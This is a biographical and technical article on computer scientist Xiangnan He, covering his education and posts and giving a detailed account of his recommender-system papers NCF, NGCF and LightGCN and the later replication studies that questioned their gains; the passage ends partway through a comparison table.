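# Xiangnan He: a career from recommender systems to editing language models

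## Who is Xiangnan He, and what posts and honours has he held?

Xiangnan He (何向南) is a computer scientist and a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. For most of his career he has worked on recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, films or posts to show each user of a shop or website. He became known in this field for three papers. Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF, 2017) uses a neural network instead of the usual formula for matching users with items. NGCF (2019) and LightGCN (2020) both make recommendations from a graph of which users chose which items. Since about 2023 he has also worked on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He is a corresponding author of AlphaEdit, which presents a method for changing facts stored in an LLM.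 The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Education and the doctorate in Singapore

According to USTC's *何向南* (2020), He studied software engineering at East China Normal University in Shanghai from September 2007 to June 2011. A month later he began a PhD in computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS), which he finished in April 2016. While still an undergraduate, he was second author of a 2010 conference paper on probabilistic databases. According to his CV on X-MOL's *何向南*, he also worked that autumn as a software engineering intern at Microsoft in Shanghai.

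He's doctoral supervisor was very probably Min-Yen Kan, who works at NUS on natural language processing and information retrieval (the study of search), rather than Tat-Seng Chua, the NUS professor who co-wrote NCF, NGCF and AlphaEdit. NUS's *KAN Min-Yen* lists He among Kan's PhD alumni, class of 2016, with a postdoctoral fellowship at NUS as his first job. Kan's research group, Web IR NLP Group @ NUS, also lists him as a doctoral alumnus on its page *Xiangnan He* and gives his thesis title, *Refining Relevance Signals in Web 2.0*. In NUS's *Research Archive*, Kan calls the group's website the most authoritative list of his past students. Neither entry uses the word "supervisor", and He may have had a co-supervisor, but a professor's list of PhD alumni almost certainly means students the professor supervised. The group dates his doctorate to March 2015, a year before the other sources, perhaps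 because it counts from a different stage of the thesis.

Between 2013 and 2016, Kan was his most frequent co-author, and much of the work mined what people write online. Two 2014 papers used readers' comments, one to group web items and the other to predict which items would become popular. *TriRank* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) moved on to recommendation, using product reviews to suggest items and explain the suggestions. Kan was also a co-author of that paper, which He presented in Melbourne that October.

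He interned at Google for two summers in this period. In 2014 he worked in New York on improving searches for chains, according to an undated CV from USTC. In 2015 he worked at Google Research in Mountain View on large-scale recommender systems that take context into account.

### The NExT years, 2016 to 2019

After his doctorate he stayed at NUS, as a research fellow from May 2016 and a senior research fellow from January 2018. Chua became his main senior collaborator during this period. Two papers they co-authored came out in July 2016, three months after his PhD ended.

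Chua directs NExT, a joint research centre of NUS and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The name stands for NUS, Extreme and Tsinghua. IMDA's *NUS Partners Tsinghua University to Set Up New Centre to Advance Frontiers* (2010) announced the launch. At the time, "extreme search" meant searching data that web search engines did not index: live streams from sensors and phones, and the constant flow of posts on forums and blogs. Chua headed the centre with Sun Maosong of Tsinghua. A Singapore government programme contributed S$10 million over five years, and contributions in kind from the two universities brought the total value to about S$20 million. NUS's *CHUA Tat Seng* lists a grant of S$12 million for the second phase, NExT++, from 2015 to 2018, under the title "Towards Web Intelligence and User Empowerment".

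Those dates overlap almost entirely with He's fellowship. His CVs name only NUS as his employer, but the dates and the co-authorship make it fairly safe to infer that he spent time with the centre. NCF came out in 2017, in the middle of that period.

He and Chua have continued to collaborate since that job ended. Chua is a co-author of AlphaEdit, which appeared eight years after NCF. People have also moved between the two groups. Yang Zhang, for example, completed a PhD under He at USTC in 2024 and then became a postdoctoral fellow with Chua. The centre's interests have shifted, and the theme of NExT's April 2026 workshop in Singapore was *Responsible AI*. Zhang spoke there on personalization, but Xiangnan He was not on the programme.

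### Professor at USTC

He moved to Hefei in the spring of 2019. USTC gives March as the starting month, while X-MOL gives April. He went straight from senior research fellow to full professor, three years after finishing his PhD. Early in the post he led two projects for China's national natural science fund, one in its general programme and one in its larger "key" category.

Sources differ on which USTC school he belongs to. USTC's profiles of 2020 and 2022 place him in its information school, as does dblp, the main bibliography of computer science. USTC Lab for Data Science's undated profile, *Xiangnan He*, places him in the School of Data Science and names him as head of the lab. It includes an award from July 2021, so it must be later than that, and it is the best official statement of his present role. The school may have a new name, since USTC now has a School of Artificial Intelligence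 and Data Science.

Nothing suggests that he has left USTC. Kan's NUS page, which carries news from March 2026, still lists him as a professor there. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, includes papers from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. One is about reducing hallucinations (false statements about what an image contains) in models that handle both images and text.

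According to the USTC Lab for Data Science, he is also an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* and *IEEE Transactions on Big Data*, and has served as a senior reviewer for SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, and for WWW, the Web Conference. He co-edited the proceedings of the 2024 China Conference on Information Retrieval.

### Honours and citation counts

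Three of his papers have received honourable mentions for best paper, the runner-up prize, at SIGIR and WWW. *Discrete Collaborative Filtering* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) represents users and items as strings of bits so that a computer can match them quickly. *Aesthetic-based Clothing Recommendation* (WWW 2018) uses the look of a garment as well as its sales history. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (SIGIR 2021) is about the tendency of recommenders to push what is already popular. Also in 2018, a short paper on how to pick training examples won a best-poster award at WWW, and a paper on dialogue systems was a best-paper finalist at ACM Multimedia.

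None of these prizes went to NCF, NGCF or LightGCN, and He is third or fourth author on each winning paper. Prize committees judge a paper in the year it appears, but NCF, NGCF and LightGCN made his reputation later, as other researchers used them. Elsevier's list of highly cited Chinese researchers reflects that later use better than the conference awards do. USTC's *中科大先研院研究生校内导师简历*, a set of supervisors' profiles from October 2022, includes the list among his honours.

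USTC's citation figures for He are old. The university's CV for him lists more than 2,200 citations and an h-index of 23, meaning 23 papers with at least 23 citations each. A Chinese summary above the CV lists more than 5,000 citations on Google Scholar. Neither figure is dated, but the CV includes the March 2019 post and the summary omits the July 2021 SIGIR award, so both probably date from between those months. They are a poor guide to his standing now, because LightGCN appeared only in 2020.

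At least two other researchers publish under the same name, one at Fudan University in Shanghai and one at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, so a search by name alone could mix in many of their papers. The bibliographers at dblp distinguish the three by number. The USTC professor's page, *Xiangnan He 0001*, listed 89 journal articles and 210 conference papers, with entries up to March 2025. The latest journal article seems to be by someone else, since it is about a robot that inspects greenhouses and has none of his usual co-authors.

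### How a recommender learns from behaviour

All three of the well-known papers start from collaborative filtering, which means predicting what a user will like from the past behaviour of many users. Leung (2008), in *Enriching User and Item Profiles for Collaborative Filtering*, distinguished two kinds of input, numerical ratings and yes-or-no records such as purchases. The system needs no description of the items. If people who bought a certain tent also tended to buy a certain stove, it can suggest the stove to the next person who buys the tent. It has little data to use when most users have interacted with only a few items, and it has none for a new user, a difficulty known as the cold-start problem.

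Few people bother to leave ratings, but clicks, purchases and viewing histories are plentiful. Such data are called implicit feedback. A purchase suggests that the user liked the item, but the lack of a purchase may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. The data therefore contain positive examples and a vast number of blanks, but no clear negative examples.

The standard way to fill in the blanks, before neural networks and for many purposes still, is matrix factorization. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, with a 1 wherever the user chose the item. Matrix factorization gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. Such a learned list is an embedding. The predicted score is the dot product of the two: multiply them position by position and add up the results,

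$$\hat{y}_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_k p_{uk}\, q_{ik}.$$

In a simple example, each embedding has two numbers. A user has (0.9, 0.2), a thriller has (0.8, 0.1) and a romance has (0.1, 0.9). The thriller scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The romance scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the system ranks the thriller first. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, although the first may look like "suspense" and the second like "love story". Training starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them until the scores are high for pairs in the record and low for most others. This also gives similar embeddings to films that the same people watched.

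Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers for each embedding. This still takes far fewer numbers than the full table: a million users and 100,000 items make 100 billion cells, while embeddings of length 64 for all of them take about 70 million numbers. The compression also allows the model to generalize, because with so few numbers it cannot memorize every cell and has to find patterns that many users share.

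Training still has to account for the blanks, because a model trained only on the 1s could fit them perfectly by giving every pair a high score. One remedy is to treat each blank as a 0 but give it less weight than a real purchase. Another is to draw a few blanks at random for every purchase and train on those. He worked on the first approach in *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback*, written with Kan, Chua and Hanwang Zhang for SIGIR 2016, and on the second in the prize-winning poster of 2018.

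To compare two recommenders, researchers usually hide part of the record, train on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of each user's list. Three measures recur in the papers, including the hit ratio at 10 and recall at 20. When the test hides one item per user, the hit ratio at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item is in their top ten, so 60 users out of 100 gives 0.6. When the test hides several, recall at 20 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top twenty, averaged over all users. A user with two of four hidden items in the top twenty has a recall of 0.5.

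Unlike either of these measures, NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) takes account of where in the list a hidden item appears. An item at rank $r$ adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points, which is 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and a third in seventh. NDCG is the list's total divided by the highest total any ordering could have. With two hidden items at ranks 1 and 3, the total is 1.5, the highest possible is about 1.63, and NDCG is 0.92.

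Because the data are one-sided, all three measures count an item as a miss if the user would have loved it but never came across it. A low score can therefore result from a poor recommender or an incomplete record. The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as which items to hide, how many others to rank them against, and how carefully the researchers tuned each competing model.

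## What did Neural Collaborative Filtering propose, and did its claims hold up?

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, WWW 2017) proposed that a recommender should learn from data how to match users with items, instead of always using the dot product as matrix factorization does. At the time, researchers who applied neural networks to recommendation mostly used them on side information, such as product descriptions or the sound of a song, and still matched users with items by a dot product. The proposed method, NCF, soon became a standard baseline for comparing new methods. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups reran the paper's experiments and found that older methods did as well or better when properly tuned.

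### The argument against the dot product

The dot product gives every position in the embeddings the same weight. He and colleagues argued that this rule is too simple for real behaviour, and illustrated this with four users. They measured how alike two users are by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number at least one chose.

Suppose that, out of five items, user 1 chose A, B, C and E, user 2 chose B and C, and user 3 chose B, C and D. These choices give the paper's similarity figures, with users 2 and 3 the most alike (0.66), followed by users 1 and 2 (0.5) and users 1 and 3 (0.4). If each user is drawn as an arrow of length one on a flat page, a smaller angle between two arrows means a larger dot product. Arrow 2 then has to lie between arrows 1 and 3 to keep the similarities in the same order.

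User 4 chose A, C, D and E, which makes this user most like user 1 (0.6), then user 3 (0.4), then user 2 (0.2). Arrow 4 should therefore go next to arrow 1. But on either side of arrow 1, it is closer to arrow 2 than to arrow 3, when it should be closer to arrow 3.

The problem arises because each user has only two numbers. With four numbers each, dot products can reproduce all six similarities exactly. He and his colleagues acknowledged that longer embeddings would solve the problem, but warned that they could make a model overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data, especially when the data are sparse. The researchers preferred to keep the embeddings short and make the matching rule more flexible.

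### Three models

Generalized matrix factorization (GMF) stays closest to the old method. It multiplies the embeddings position by position, gives each position a learned weight $h_k$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k h_k\, p_{uk}\, q_{ik}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the user is (0.9, 0.2) and the thriller is (0.8, 0.1), so the products are 0.72 and 0.02. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 1.45 and the score is 0.81. If every weight is 1 and $\sigma$ is left out, GMF is ordinary matrix factorization.

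The second model uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network made of successive layers. It joins the two embeddings end to end and passes the longer list through the layers:

$$z_1 = \begin{bmatrix} p_u \\ q_i \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z_{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_l z_{l-1} + b_l), \qquad \hat{y}_{ui} = \sigma(h^\top z_L).$$

Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs using learned weights $W_l$, adds learned offsets $b_l$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Each layer is half as wide as the one before. For example, two embeddings of length 16 form a joined list of 32 numbers, and the next layers have 16 and 8.

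The hidden layers are essential. Without them, the score is the sum of a user term and an item term. The user term is the same for every item, so every user gets the same ranking. In the experiments, the model without hidden layers did no better than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

NeuMF, short for neural matrix factorization, runs GMF and the perceptron side by side. It joins the output of GMF's elementwise product to the perceptron's last layer, and computes one score from the combined list:

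$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sigma\left(h^\top \begin{bmatrix} p_u^G \odot q_i^G \\ z_L \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The superscript $G$ marks embeddings that only the GMF part uses. The perceptron has its own embeddings, so each part can use the length that suits it.

He and colleagues trained all three models as classifiers that separate chosen items from others. The training minimizes the log loss,

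$$L = -\sum_{(u,i)} \big[\, y_{ui}\log \hat{y}_{ui} + (1-y_{ui})\log(1-\hat{y}_{ui}) \,\big],$$

where $y_{ui}$ is 1 for a real choice and 0 for a blank. A score of 0.9 for a real choice adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. For each real choice they drew four blanks at random as negative examples, with a fresh draw in every round of training. Between three and six worked best.

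Pretraining also improved NeuMF's results by 2.2% on one dataset and 1.1% on the other. He and his colleagues first trained GMF and the perceptron separately, then copied their learned parameters into NeuMF, gave the two parts equal weight in the output, and continued training.

### The results in 2017

The first dataset was a MovieLens collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. Xiangnan He and his colleagues counted every rating, high or low, as a choice. The second dataset, from Pinterest, held 1.5 million pins by 55,187 users, each pin an image saved to a board. For each user, they hid the latest choice and had each model rank it among 100 random items the user had not chosen. They measured the hit ratio and NDCG for the top ten. Random guessing would give a hit ratio of about 0.1.

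They compared their models with a popularity ranking, a method that recommends items similar to those a user already chose (ItemKNN), and two forms of matrix factorization. One of these, BPR, learns to rank chosen items above others. The other, eALS, came from He's own SIGIR paper the year before. NeuMF beat eALS by 4.5% and BPR by 4.9% on average. Adding layers to the perceptron also helped, raising the MovieLens hit ratio at its largest size from 0.687 with one hidden layer to 0.707 with four.

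On its own, the perceptron with three hidden layers performed slightly worse than GMF, which is hardly more than a dot product. The comparison also left out SLIM, a well-known linear method that predicts each item from a weighted combination of other items. He and colleagues explained that SLIM models relations between items, so a difference in results might not come from the matching rule. That was a fair reason to exclude SLIM from a study of matching rules, but it left open whether NeuMF was the best recommender available.

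### Weak baselines

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. NCF was among the seven, partly because its code and data were public.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a mistake in the NCF code. A neural network trains over many passes through the data, and researchers should use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. The NCF code instead picked the stopping point with the best score on the test data, which inflates the result. Ferrari Dacrema's team corrected this and tuned the simple methods, trying 35 settings for each.

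On Pinterest, ItemKNN then scored a hit ratio of 0.874 against NeuMF's 0.872, and it also led on NDCG. The original study had included ItemKNN but had varied only the number of neighbours, not other settings such as the similarity measure. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beat the nearest-neighbour methods, but SLIM scored slightly higher, at 0.716 to NeuMF's 0.712. These margins are small enough that the results are closer to ties than defeats, but a method that only ties with much older ones is a poor benchmark for progress.

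By then, NCF had become a standard baseline. One 2018 paper on a method called MCRec copied NeuMF's settings from an earlier publication without tuning them for its own data, and a properly tuned ItemKNN beat MCRec too. In a longer study of 26 papers, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues called the lack of proper tuning of baselines probably their most striking observation. They observed that researchers put great effort into their own method and little into the baselines, and suggested that training time is one reason: NeuMF took four hours to train on MovieLens and more than two days on Pinterest, while SLIM took 4 minutes and 12 minutes.

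The longer study also covered ConvNCF, a 2018 successor to NCF by He and others. The ConvNCF experiments used an embedding length of 64 for every baseline, although the best length differs between methods, and again used the test data to choose when to stop training. Nearest-neighbour methods beat ConvNCF on all but one measurement. Such faults were common, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did not blame neural networks as such. One neural method, Mult-VAE, beat their simple baselines by 10 to 20%, and on one dataset it also beat the more advanced non-neural methods.

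### A well-tuned dot product

It was still unclear whether a perceptron matches users and items better than a dot product does. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues at Google Research tested this directly in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020). Using NCF's published data and evaluation code, they trained ordinary matrix factorization with an added term for each user's and item's general level, and with the same log loss and sampled negatives as NCF. They tuned the learning rate, the number of negatives and the regularization (a penalty on large numbers in the embeddings, which limits overfitting) on validation data only.

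The table gives the scores for the top ten. For the 2017 models it shows the best result at any size.

| Method | MovieLens hit ratio | MovieLens NDCG | Pinterest hit ratio | Pinterest NDCG | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron alone | 0.707 | 0.432 | 0.873 | 0.550 | He and colleagues |
| NeuMF, pretrained | 0.730 | 0.447 | 0.880 | 0.558 | He and colleagues |
| NeuMF, stopping point corrected | 0.712 | 0.437 | 0.872 | 0.554 | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues |
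| Tuned matrix factorization | 0.729 | 0.452 | 0.890 | 0.579 | Rendle and colleagues |

The dot product beat the perceptron at every embedding length. It also beat pretrained NeuMF in every comparison except the MovieLens hit ratio with the longest embeddings, where the difference was a few users out of 6,040. The dot product kept improving as embeddings got longer, so with the right regularization it did not show the overfitting that He and colleagues had feared.

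GMF's poor results in 2017 are hard to explain, since it is almost the same model as matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues pointed out that its extra weights add no power, because a model can absorb them into the embeddings. The weights can also make regularization ineffective, because training can shrink all the embeddings and enlarge the weights to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. Poor tuning may explain the rest of the shortfall.

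The comparison also has a weakness. Rendle and colleagues retuned their dot product but copied the scores of NeuMF and the perceptron from the 2017 paper. The copied scores were inflated in one respect, because they came from the best stopping point on the test data, but Rendle and colleagues conceded that better tuning might have raised them. Their result refutes the evidence that the perceptron is superior, but it does not prove that no perceptron could beat the dot product.

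A large enough perceptron can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, but it can still do worse than the dot product because training has to find suitable weights. To measure how hard this is, Rendle and colleagues generated random embeddings, labelled each pair with its dot product plus some noise, and trained perceptrons to predict the labels. With embeddings of length 128 and data from 128,000 simulated users, the perceptron's error was more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. For comparison, entrants to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had needed about a year to reduce the typical error by 0.01. More data and wider layers narrowed the gap, but the amount of data the perceptron needed grew quickly with the length of the embeddings.

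The dot product is also faster. A perceptron needs roughly $d^2$ operations to score one item with embeddings of length $d$, and the dot product needs $d$. More importantly, search methods can find the items with the highest dot products among millions in a few milliseconds without scoring them all. Rendle and colleagues knew of no such method for perceptrons.

### Later evidence on both sides

Anelli, Di Noia and two co-authors (2021) retrained both models in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization* and confirmed that matrix factorization was more accurate. It scored a hit ratio of 0.731 on MovieLens, compared with 0.695 for NeuMF, a statistically significant difference. NeuMF recommended a wider range of the catalogue across all users, and its lists were more varied. But iALS, an older form of matrix factorization, also did well on variety,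 so a neural network is not the only way to get it.

These retests kept the 2017 procedure of ranking each hidden item against 100 random ones, which can order methods differently than ranking the whole catalogue does. *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) instead ranked every film in a smaller MovieLens dataset, and matrix factorization still won on every ranking measure.

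Their theoretical results were more mixed. They proved that very wide versions of both models reduce to the same type of predictor, so neither is clearly more expressive. When the test data are a random part of a fixed table of users and items, as in most published experiments, the upper limit they derived for the error falls faster for matrix factorization as data accumulate. When the test pairs are fresh samples, and the evaluation corrects for which items users had a chance to see, the limits favour NCF. This is the best argument for NCF, though a smaller upper limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error in practice.

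He and his co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021), which He co-wrote. The survey presents perceptrons as a way to capture complex patterns, but concludes that the simple dot product is "much more efficient", especially in large online systems. This conclusion accepts the point about speed but does not address accuracy. LightGCN (2020) had already returned to the dot product.

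### What survived

The claim that NeuMF outperforms matrix factorization did not hold up, at least on the data that He and colleagues chose. Their training method fared better, since the dot product that beat NeuMF used the same log loss and sampled negatives. The general framework also proved easy to extend, because other researchers could change the inputs or the layers and keep the rest. For example, *Joint Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) added a second network that learns features of users and items from their ratings. *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2021) adapted the method to federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices. It also repeated the original argument against the dot product, a year after the Google retest.

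The idea of learning the matching rule has since returned in other forms. In *LiNR* (2024), LinkedIn engineers gave a perceptron the elementwise product of the embeddings, which is also the core of GMF, and found that with proper tuning the perceptron reliably beat the dot product. According to *Retrieval with Learned Similarities* (2024), the best retrieval systems have moved to learned matching rules. It favours a rule called mixture-of-logits, which computes several dot products and learns how much weight to give each one for a particular user and item. It also presents a fast search method for this rule, which largely answers the earlier objection about speed. Both designs build multiplication into the model, so the network does not have to learn it from joined embeddings.

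NCF now serves mainly as a teaching example and as reference code. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning covers NeuMF in its section *Neural Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Ranking*. NVIDIA offers its own version in *NCF for PyTorch*, which it tests on a larger MovieLens dataset. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, the original code had 1,833 stars and 658 forks (copies for further work) on GitHub by April 2025, although it was last updated in August 2022.

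## How do NGCF and LightGCN recommend from a graph, and what did the simpler model show?

NCF changed the rule for comparing a user's embedding with an item's. NGCF and LightGCN kept the dot product for that comparison and changed the embeddings, mixing into each one the embeddings of its neighbours in a graph of who chose what. NGCF did this with a neural network. A year later, LightGCN removed most of the network and was more accurate. Other groups have since reproduced most of LightGCN's scores, but also found that several simpler methods, some much older, match or beat it on the same data.

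### A graph with two sides

The graph has a node for every user and every item, and links join each user to the items they chose. No link joins two users or two items, so the graph is bipartite. It holds the same information as the table of 1s and blanks in matrix factorization, but makes indirect connections easier to follow.

Suppose Ann bought a tent and a stove, and Ben bought a stove and a lantern. One link from Ann leads to an item she already owns. Two links lead through the stove to Ben, whose taste overlaps with hers. Three links (Ann, stove, Ben, lantern) lead to the lantern, which Ann doesn't own. Since every path from a user to an item has an odd number of links, three is the fewest that can reach a new item. In a larger graph, several such paths may lead to the same item, which makes it a better recommendation.

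Ordinary matrix factorization uses the links only as training targets. It may place Ann near the lantern, but its formula doesn't ensure this. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) therefore built the links into the calculation of the embeddings. Xiang Wang, then at NUS, was first author, and Xiangnan He was the corresponding author.

### How NGCF updates an embedding

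NGCF computes a "message" from each item $i$ to each user $u$ who chose it:

$$m_{u\leftarrow i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}\Big(W_1 e_i + W_2\,(e_i \odot e_u)\Big).$$

Here $|N_u|$ is the number of items the user chose and $|N_i|$ is the number of users who chose the item, so a link to a very popular item counts for less. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices that control which features to pass on and how to combine them. The product $e_i \odot e_u$ makes the message depend on how well the item fits the user.

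The user's new embedding adds up the messages and a transformed copy of the old embedding:

$$e_u^{(1)} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\Big(W_1 e_u + \sum_{i \in N_u} m_{u\leftarrow i}\Big).$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Such a nonlinearity normally helps a neural network represent patterns that weighted sums alone cannot. NGCF updates each item's embedding in the same way, from the users who chose it. This update is a graph convolution, and NGCF repeats it with new matrices at each layer. After two layers Ann's embedding contains information from Ben, and after three it also contains information from the lantern.

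NGCF then joins the original embedding and the three updated ones end to end. Each has 64 numbers, so every user and item gets a list of 256. The score for a user and an item is the dot product of their lists. Training uses the BPR loss, which compares each item a user chose with one randomly drawn item the user has not chosen. On the smallest dataset, the matrices add only about 24,000 parameters to the 4.5 million in the embeddings, but one pass through the training data took about 80 seconds, compared with 20 for matrix factorization.

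Wang and colleagues tested NGCF on three datasets, keeping only users and items with at least ten interactions:

- Gowalla has about 1.0 million check-ins by 29,858 users at 40,981 places.
- Yelp2018 has about 1.6 million interactions between 31,668 users and 38,048 local businesses.
- Amazon-Book has about 3.0 million interactions between 52,643 users and 91,599 books.

They hid a fifth of each user's choices and ranked every item that the user had not chosen in the training data. This was a harder test than NCF's, which ranked against only 100 random items. The baselines were matrix factorization, NeuMF, a memory network called CMN, and three graph-based methods (HOP-Rec, GC-MC and PinSage). The table gives recall and NDCG at 20 from the corrected version of the paper, which fixed errors in the Yelp2018 data and in the NDCG calculation. The last row gives LightGCN's scores from 2020.

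| Method | Gowalla recall | Yelp2018 recall | Amazon-Book recall | Gowalla NDCG | Yelp2018 NDCG | Amazon-Book NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.1291 | 0.0433 | 0.0250 | 0.1109 | 0.0354 | 0.0196 |
| NeuMF | 0.1399 | 0.0451 | 0.0258 | 0.1212 | 0.0363 | 0.0200 |
| CMN | 0.1405 | 0.0457 | 0.0267 | 0.1221 | 0.0369 | 0.0218 |
| HOP-Rec | 0.1399 | 0.0517 | 0.0309 | 0.1214 | 0.0428 | 0.0232 |
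| GC-MC | 0.1395 | 0.0462 | 0.0288 | 0.1204 | 0.0379 | 0.0224 |
| PinSage | 0.1380 | 0.0471 | 0.0282 | 0.1196 | 0.0393 | 0.0219 |
| NGCF | 0.1569 | 0.0579 | 0.0337 | 0.1327 | 0.0477 | 0.0261 |
| LightGCN | 0.1830 | 0.0649 | 0.0411 | 0.1554 | 0.0530 | 0.0315 |

NGCF's recall was 9 to 12% higher than the best baseline's on each dataset. On Gowalla, the gain in NDCG was about 8% for the less active users but only 1.3% for the most active, as we would expect if the graph compensates for missing data.

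Most of the benefit came from the first layer. On Gowalla, recall was 0.1556 with one layer and 0.1569 with three. One layer already brings the three-link path into the score, because Ann's updated embedding includes the stove's embedding, the lantern's includes Ben's, and the dot product compares the two updated embeddings. The small gain from adding layers is therefore not evidence against that path.

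### What LightGCN took out

NGCF took its weight matrices and nonlinearity from graph networks built for other tasks. *LightGCN* (He et al., 2020) tested whether a recommender needs them. The experiments used the published NGCF code with two layers, added the layers' outputs together instead of joining them end to end, and removed the weight matrices, the nonlinearity, or both.

On Gowalla, the full NGCF had a recall of 0.1547. Removing only the nonlinearity barely changed this (0.1536), but removing only the matrices raised it to 0.1686. Removing both raised it to 0.1742, 13% above the full model. On Amazon-Book, removing both raised recall by 21%, from 0.0330 to 0.0399. All the variants used the settings that worked best for the full model, so the comparison, if anything, favoured it.

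The stripped-down version also fitted the training data better, so overfitting was not the main problem. NGCF could in principle match the version without matrices by learning matrices that leave their input unchanged, but training did not find a solution as good.

He and colleagues attribute the result to the model's input. Graph networks of this type were designed for tasks such as sorting research papers by topic, where each node has real features, such as the words of a title and abstract. A weight matrix can then learn which words matter. In collaborative filtering, a node has only an ID, which is an arbitrary label, and training sets every number in its embedding. If a different mixture of those numbers would work better, training can put it directly into the embedding. A matrix adds no information and makes good values harder to find.

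LightGCN also drops the elementwise product and the user's own term from each update. What is left is a normalized sum over neighbours, followed by an average over the layers:

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\; e_i^{(k)}, \qquad e_u = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} e_u^{(k)}.$$

The same rule gives the item embeddings, and the score is again a dot product. The only trainable parameters are the starting embeddings, so the model has as many parameters as matrix factorization.

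In the shop example, suppose the starting embeddings are (1, 0) for Ann and the tent, (0, 1) for Ben and the lantern, and (0.5, 0.5) for the stove. Ann's score for the lantern is then 0. Ann has two links, the tent has one and the stove has two, so one step gives

$$e_{\text{Ann}}^{(1)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\sqrt{1}}(1, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\sqrt{2}}(0.5, 0.5) \approx (0.96,\ 0.25).$$

The lantern's only neighbour is Ben, so its new embedding is 0.71 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.71). Averaging each new embedding with the original gives about (0.98, 0.13) for Ann and (0, 0.85) for the lantern. Their dot product is 0.11, so the lantern now has a positive score for Ann without any training.

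A second step turns Ann's embedding into 0.75 of her starting embedding plus 0.25 of Ben's. If 100 people had bought the stove, Ben's share would be 0.005. Sharing an obscure purchase therefore brings two users closer than sharing a popular one, which makes sense because an obscure purchase reveals more about taste.

Too many steps make all the embeddings alike, a problem called over-smoothing. When He and colleagues used only the last layer, accuracy usually peaked at two steps and was worst at four. Averaging the layers prevented that decline, but on Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book, using only the last layer of a two-step model was more accurate than averaging.

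Overall, LightGCN's recall and NDCG were about 16% higher than NGCF's. The useful part of NGCF was the sum over neighbours, and the neural network around it had made the recommendations less accurate.

### Replications and older methods

Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering*, reimplemented six graph recommenders and ran them with their published settings. LightGCN's recall was 0.1826 on Gowalla, 0.0629 on Yelp2018 and 0.0419 on Amazon-Book, all close to the original scores. NGCF's scores were slightly below the originals on all three datasets. Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023), in *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced*, also reproduced the original findings.

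Anelli and colleagues then added four older types of method that the graph papers had mostly left out. ItemKNN works from similar items, and UserKNN works from similar users. EASE is a linear model related to SLIM. RP³β takes short random walks on the same user–item graph and learns no embeddings. The researchers tried 20 settings for each and repeated the comparison on two datasets new to this line of research, Allrecipes (recipes) and BookCrossing (books), where they tuned the graph models too. The table shows recall at 20. GF-CF, a graph method from 2021, computes its answer directly with matrix algebra instead of training gradually.

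| Method | Gowalla | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book | Allrecipes | BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 0.1556 | 0.0556 | 0.0319 | 0.0291 | 0.0670 |
| LightGCN | 0.1826 | 0.0629 | 0.0419 | 0.0459 | 0.0803 |
| UserKNN | 0.1685 | 0.0630 | 0.0582 | 0.0339 | 0.0871 |
| ItemKNN | 0.1409 | 0.0610 | 0.0634 | 0.0326 | 0.0779 |
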